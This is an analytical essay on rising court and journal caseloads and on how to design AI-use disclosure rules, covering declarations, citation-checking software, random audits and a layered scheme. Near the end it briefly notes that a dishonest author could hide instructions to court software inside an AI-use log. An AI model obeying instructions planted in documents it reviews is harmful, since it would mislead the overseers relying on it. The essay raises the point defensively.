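When Alan Diner joined Canada's Federal Court in 2014, it typically received 5,000 to 6,000 immigration cases a year. Diner, now chief justice, expects more than 33,000 in 2026, The Canadian Press reported in *Federal Court staff work weekends, on vacation to keep up with cases* (2026). The court has 44 judges, the same number as in 2020. If they shared 33,000 cases equally, each would get 750 a year, or about three every working day. The forecast may be high, since parties filed only a little over 14,000 of these cases in the first half of the year, but 28,000 were pending.

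The main reasons for the surge, rather than AI, are the rise in immigration after the pandemic and a border security law, passed in March 2026, that sends many more refugee claimants to the Federal Court. Technology may have added to the court's work indirectly. Lethbridge News Now quoted a critic who argued that the immigration department's use of technology saves nothing overall because it moves the work to the court. A disclosure rule can also shift work to the people who receive the statements, if it produces more than they can read.

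The Federal Court responded to its backlog in June 2026 by doubling the time immigration applicants have to file their records, from 45 to 90 days (Khan, 2026, *Federal Court notes ‘historic backlog’ in update to immigration case guidelines*). It had already planned shorter hearings and lower page limits for some visa cases, according to the Canadian Bar Association's minutes from May 2025. The latest federal budget adds $58 million for court administration, but the court did not yet know how the government would divide it (Baxter, 2026, *Lawyers unsure if extra funding can reduce massive caseload at Federal Court*). *Federal budget fails to throw ‘drowning’ courts a life ring* (CBA National Magazine, 2026) argues that the money leaves federal courts no further ahead after cuts the year before.

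In Britain, judges worry more about AI itself. Lord Briggs, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, expects a "tsunami" of small and medium-sized claims from people without lawyers. In *AI and Civil Justice* (2026), he points out that an AI platform may draft a claim in seconds, while court staff and judges need far longer just to read it. Employment tribunal claims rose by 39% in a year, and the backlog reached 64,000 in March, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*. The tribunals' presidents thought AI was probably making claims more complex. An employment lawyer replied that the delays began years before generative AI.

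The evidence that AI causes the extra work is still weak. By October the employment judges were describing AI's contribution as anecdotal, according to EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026). Australia's Federal Court assigned 861 cases involving self-represented litigants to judges in its last financial year, up from 477, but the court's figures do not link the rise to AI, according to EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026).

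Judges have better evidence about length because they can see it on the page. In *Will AI Replace Lawyers?*, the barrister Lee (2026) discusses an English litigant who filed a 300-page skeleton argument written with ChatGPT. According to Rose, Sir Colin Birss's proposed page limit would allow perhaps five pages for explaining the case and any number of exhibits. A litigant could still move the rest of the argument into the exhibits, but the judge would know which five pages to read first. Birss also said that AI often helps these litigants explain their cases more clearly.

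Amy Salyzyn, a Canadian law professor quoted by Mach (2026) in *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*, says that judges and tribunal members must receive long filings and consider how to deal with them. Journals have more control over their workload because an editor can reject a manuscript without sending it to reviewers.

Journal and conference editors have a lot to read. The 13 JAMA Network journals received about 4,000 manuscripts a month between August 2023 and October 2025. ICML rejected 497 papers over reviewers' AI use, about 2% of submissions, which implies a total near 25,000. The FDA received an average of only about 60 submissions with AI components a year between 2016 and 2023. That is few enough for reviewers to discuss a model with its sponsor, but each submission may contain far more technical detail than a court receives.

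### Whether readers act on a disclosure

According to Schmitz, Diner hoped that declarations would alert opposing lawyers, who would then do most of the checking. But Canada's Federal Court has received so few declarations that nobody can tell whether lawyers are doing this.

In *Hussein*, it happened the other way round: checking the citations exposed the undeclared AI use.

In *1182573 B.C. Ltd. v Gerber*, an October 2026 case, a man representing himself told Justice Susan Griffin of the British Columbia Court of Appeal that he had relied on AI to prepare his submissions. Mach reports that Griffin's ruling identifies no specific AI-generated error in them. She used the ruling to warn litigants in general that courts receive long, incomprehensible submissions and lists of irrelevant cases, and wrote that "judges are a limited human resource". Although she knew he had used AI, she still had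 to work out whether the submissions contained a legal argument.

Readers who find a serious problem may still not act on it. Canadian adjudicators took no action in about a third of the fake-case decisions that Macintosh Zheng reviewed, so a busy adjudicator is unlikely to pay more attention to a one-line declaration in an otherwise tidy filing than to a fake case.

None of this measures how often declarations change what readers do. A court that receives enough of them could find out by comparing how often opponents challenge citations in filings with and without a declaration. If the rates were the same, the declarations would not be worth the time they take.

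### Why a bare declaration loses value

A bare declaration that AI was used helps readers choose what to check, but it works well only while few people use AI.

Suppose that 2% of AI-assisted filings and 0.2% of all others contain a fabricated citation. These figures are invented, because nobody knows the real ones. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had listed 100 suspected and confirmed British cases by October, but calculating a rate would also require knowing how many filings used AI.

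Take 1,000 filings, 20% of them written with AI. The 200 AI-assisted filings contain four fabrications on average, and the other 800 contain 1.6. That makes 5.6 in 1,000, an average risk of 0.56%. If everyone who used AI declares it, a declared filing has a risk of 2%, which is 3.6 times the average. In general, if *a* is the share of filings that use AI:

relative risk = 2% ÷ (*a* × 2% + (1 − *a*) × 0.2%)

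| Share of filings that use AI | Average risk | Risk of a declared filing compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.29% | 6.9 times |
| 20% | 0.56% | 3.6 times |
| 50% | 1.10% | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 1.82% | 1.1 times |

AI-assisted filings are ten times as risky as the others in every row. As more filings declare AI use, the declaration becomes less useful because it narrows the search less. When 20% of filings declare it, a clerk who checks only those finds 71% of the fabrications. When 90% do, the clerk finds nearly all of them but has to check 900 filings out of 1,000, so skipping the rest saves little work.

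The calculation also assumes that people declare their AI use. If 20% of filings use AI but only a tenth of those contain a declaration, the clerk checks 20 filings and can expect to find about 7% of the fabrications. With compliance that low, a reader who relies on declarations does worse than one who ignores them and checks a few citations in every filing.

A statement of what AI did stays useful for longer than a bare declaration that AI was used. Suppose 90% of filings use AI, but AI found the cases in only 20%, and the 2% risk applies only to those. A filing that states "AI found some of the cases cited here" is then 3.6 times as risky as average, just as a filing with a bare declaration was when few people used AI. If nearly everyone comes to use AI for research, that statement will stop being useful too.

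A witness who declares that they did not use AI is promising that the account is their own. That promise matters just as much if a chatbot wrote every other document in the case.

### Five ways to spend scarce attention

| Method | Who checks | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Read every statement | A clerk, an editor or a peer reviewer | Routine statements look alike, so readers begin to skim |
| Run every citation through software | Registry or journal staff, who look at whatever the software flags | It misses real sources that don't support the point, and everything that isn't a citation |
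| Require a short statement, with detail on request | The opponent, a peer reviewer or an agency's reviewer | Nobody asks, or the author can't remember |
| Require disclosure only above a risk threshold | The opposing expert, an agency's reviewer or an inspector | The author rates the risk too low, and nobody looks |
| Audit at random | A clerk, a professional regulator or an inspector | It rarely catches someone who files once |

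Reading 24,000 disclosure statements at two minutes each would take 800 hours. The reader would learn who used AI, but not whether the documents are right.

Citation software does better on the one error it covers, fabricated authorities. Suppose each of the 24,000 filings cites ten authorities, and the software wrongly flags one real authority in 1,000, perhaps because a tribunal never published the decision. That makes 240 false alarms. At a 0.56% risk, about 134 filings would also contain a fabrication. At five minutes per flag, a clerk could check the whole year's flags in about 31 hours. These inputs are invented too, but even with ten times as many false alarms, the work would take only about 210 hours.

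The software also works without a declaration, so it catches people who don't disclose their AI use. Daniel Linna, who teaches law and technology at Northwestern University, told Law360 that instead of banning AI for people without lawyers, judges could check their citations with the research tools courts already have. A court could run the check when a document arrives and give the filer a few days to fix any citations the software can't find, which would spare an honest litigant a sanctions hearing.

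Someone has to ask how a piece of evidence was produced, because a citation check is not enough. It would not have helped in *R v Gibson*, where a police officer's chatbot strengthened a victim's statement without citing anything, and it would not find the liver injuries that a drug company's model missed.

If filers give details of their AI use only on request, the reader with the strongest reason to ask can decide whether to seek them. In an ordinary lawsuit, that is the opponent. But in a Canadian immigration case the opponent is always the government, whose lawyers face the same surge of cases as the court. Peer reviewers are usually unpaid and have little reason to ask for a log of AI use. The method probably works best at a drug regulator, where a paid reviewer can hold up an application until the company answers.

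A risk threshold saves the most reading, but someone has to decide which documents are above it. The Civil Justice Council's recommendations, as reported by Legal Futures, set the threshold by type of document, so witnesses of fact make a declaration about AI and advocates don't. Authors can't avoid such a rule by arguing that their document is low-risk, but the rule doesn't account for how much each document matters to the decision. The FDA asks sponsors to rate the risk of their own models, which suits individual cases better but gives sponsors a reason to choose a low rating. A badly placed threshold will go unnoticed unless someone examines some of the documents below it.

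### What random audits could do

An audit checks documents that no other method selects, including those whose authors disclosed nothing. The example below uses 24,000 filings, the number of cases Canada's Federal Court expected in 2024. The other inputs are illustrative.

Suppose the court picks 2% of the filings at random and an auditor spends an hour on each. That is 480 filings and 480 hours, or about 12 weeks of full-time work for one person. A lawyer who breaks the disclosure rule once has a 2% chance of an audit. A lawyer who breaks it in 50 filings would have to escape 50 times:

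0.98^50 = 36%

The auditor therefore has a 64% chance of catching this lawyer at least once. The chance is 18% for someone who breaks the rule in ten filings.

Suppose instead that the court collects a log with every AI-assisted filing, that half of the filings are AI-assisted, and that a clerk reads each log for ten minutes. Reading the 12,000 logs would take 2,000 hours, more than four times as long as the audits. In ten minutes, the clerk could see whether a log looks complete but not whether it is true. In an hour, an auditor could open the cited cases, ask the lawyer how a paragraph came about, and compare the log with evidence the lawyer doesn't control, such as the AI provider's usage records.

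The 64% probability depends on the auditor recognising every breach. If the auditor recognises only half, the probability over 50 filings falls to about 40%. AI detectors would not help much because they make errors, so the auditor would have to rely on records and the lawyer's answers.

Audits can also give an author who thinks only about consequences a reason to disclose. If the sanction is $17,550, as it was for one Canadian lawyer, a 2% chance of an audit makes the average penalty for not disclosing $351 per filing. That is more than the $25 of the lawyer's time a declaration might take, but less than the $500 the lawyer might expect it to cost the client. Auditing 3% of filings would raise the average penalty to about $527 and take 720 hours of work. With the $100 penalty from *Hussein*, a 2% audit rate makes the average penalty $2 per filing.

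Even if an audit deterred nobody, it would help courts estimate how often filings break the rule, which they don't currently know. If 24 of the 480 audited filings broke it, the court could estimate that between 3% and 7% of all filings did. The sample would contain only two or three fabricated citations, too few to estimate their rate reliably, but citation software would already have checked every filing for them.

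The audit workload would grow with the caseload. According to a speech published by the Barreau de Montréal (2025), the court received more than 27,000 cases in 2024, rather than 24,000. Auditing 2% of Diner's 33,000 immigration cases would take 660 hours. Each case also contains several documents, so an auditor would have to choose one document from each case or spend longer.

Audits work least well for people who go to court only once. A refugee claimant without a lawyer has a 2% chance of being asked about a rule they may never have heard of, and probably has no log. It would be fairer to audit only lawyers, who file repeatedly and can learn from a colleague's bad experience, and to rely on citation checks for everyone else.

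### A layered design

These methods fail in different ways, so a rule-maker could combine them and give each reader only as much as that reader can use.

| Layer | Court | Journal | Drug regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line for every reader | On the first page of the filing | Before the references | In the cover letter |
| Detail on request | For the opponent or the judge | For editors and peer reviewers | For the agency's reviewers |
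| Full log, with cause | For the lawyer's professional regulator | For the publisher's or university's integrity office | For inspectors |

The line should give the use and the check, because a bare declaration will soon mark almost every document. Everyone should have to supply one, including authors who used no AI. A lawyer's line might read as follows (the wording is an illustration):

> AI found some of the cases cited here and edited the text. I have read every case.

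If the opposing side asks, the lawyer would have a fixed time, perhaps a week, to name the AI tool, the paragraphs it was used for and the checks made on them. A log of AI use makes that possible, and most authors would never have to hand theirs over.

Only an auditor with cause, such as a fabricated citation or an answer that contradicts another record, would see the full log. A random audit would not count as cause, so it would start with the detail any opponent could request and a few log entries the auditor chooses, which the author can prove genuine without revealing the rest. If those entries looked wrong, the auditor could ask for the full log. In court cases the auditor should not be the judge, because a lawyer's log may contain privileged notes about weaknesses in the client's case.

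A one-line disclosure is not enough for evidence that readers can't check. An expert who used a model to sort inspection records should still describe the method in the report, and the sponsor of a high-risk model should still bring its plan to the FDA before testing the model. In these cases, the expert and the sponsor would provide the second layer of disclosure at the start.

Suppose that readers spend ten seconds on each of 24,000 lines, ask for detail in 3% of filings and spend 20 minutes on each answer. The lines would take 67 hours and the answers 240 hours. With 480 hours of audits and 31 hours of citation checks, the total is about 820 hours, well under half the time needed to read 12,000 logs. Opponents would do much of the reading and asking, so the court's share would be smaller.

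### Objections

The audits in the example would take about a quarter of one person's year. That is little for a court with 44 judges, but the court may not have even that much time. Its previous chief justice, Paul Crampton, said in 2025 that the clerks were already "maxed out", according to Schmitz. Professional regulators could do the audits instead and charge the lawyers they regulate. If they refused, a court with money for only one measure should fund the citation check.

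Another objection is that the design rewards people who know how to ask. A company's lawyers would request the details every time, while an unrepresented opponent might not realise that they could. The court could reduce this gap by sending a standard request form with every filing. A rich party could also request details repeatedly to run up the other side's costs, but a limit of one request per document would prevent most of this.

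The hardest objection to limiting disclosure is that overseers could use AI to read it. If software can read 12,000 logs in an afternoon, reading time is no longer scarce, and courts might as well collect everything. Briggs thinks AI will inevitably have to help court staff and judges deal with AI-drafted claims. Diner has said that the Federal Court must consider whether judges can use AI to cope with their caseload, though not to make decisions.

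In a similar test, the court had AI and law clerks write memos on the same topics, then asked judges to guess which was which. The judges preferred the AI memo in almost a quarter of the cases, Crampton told Schmitz in October 2025. Models have improved a great deal since, so this result probably understates what they could do for a clerk now.

But someone still has to act on what the software finds. If it flagged 5% of the 12,000 logs and each flag took an hour to resolve, that would be 600 hours of work, more than the random audits take. Checking flagged logs might well uncover more breaches per hour than checking a random sample, so the time could be well spent.

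Software that made disclosures easy to read would also tempt rule-makers to ask for more. If each log took its author two extra hours to prepare for filing, 12,000 logs would take 24,000 hours, and clients would pay for most of that time. Courts would hold thousands of confidential logs they didn't need. Authors would also learn to write for the software, or have their own AI do it, and a dishonest author could hide instructions to the software in the log.

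AI could still help within the layered design by running the citation checks, comparing an author's one-line disclosure with the answer to a request, and suggesting which log entries an auditor should open. People would decide whom to question and whether to impose a penalty. They should also keep choosing some audits at random, because a court that examines only what the software flags can't discover what the software misses.
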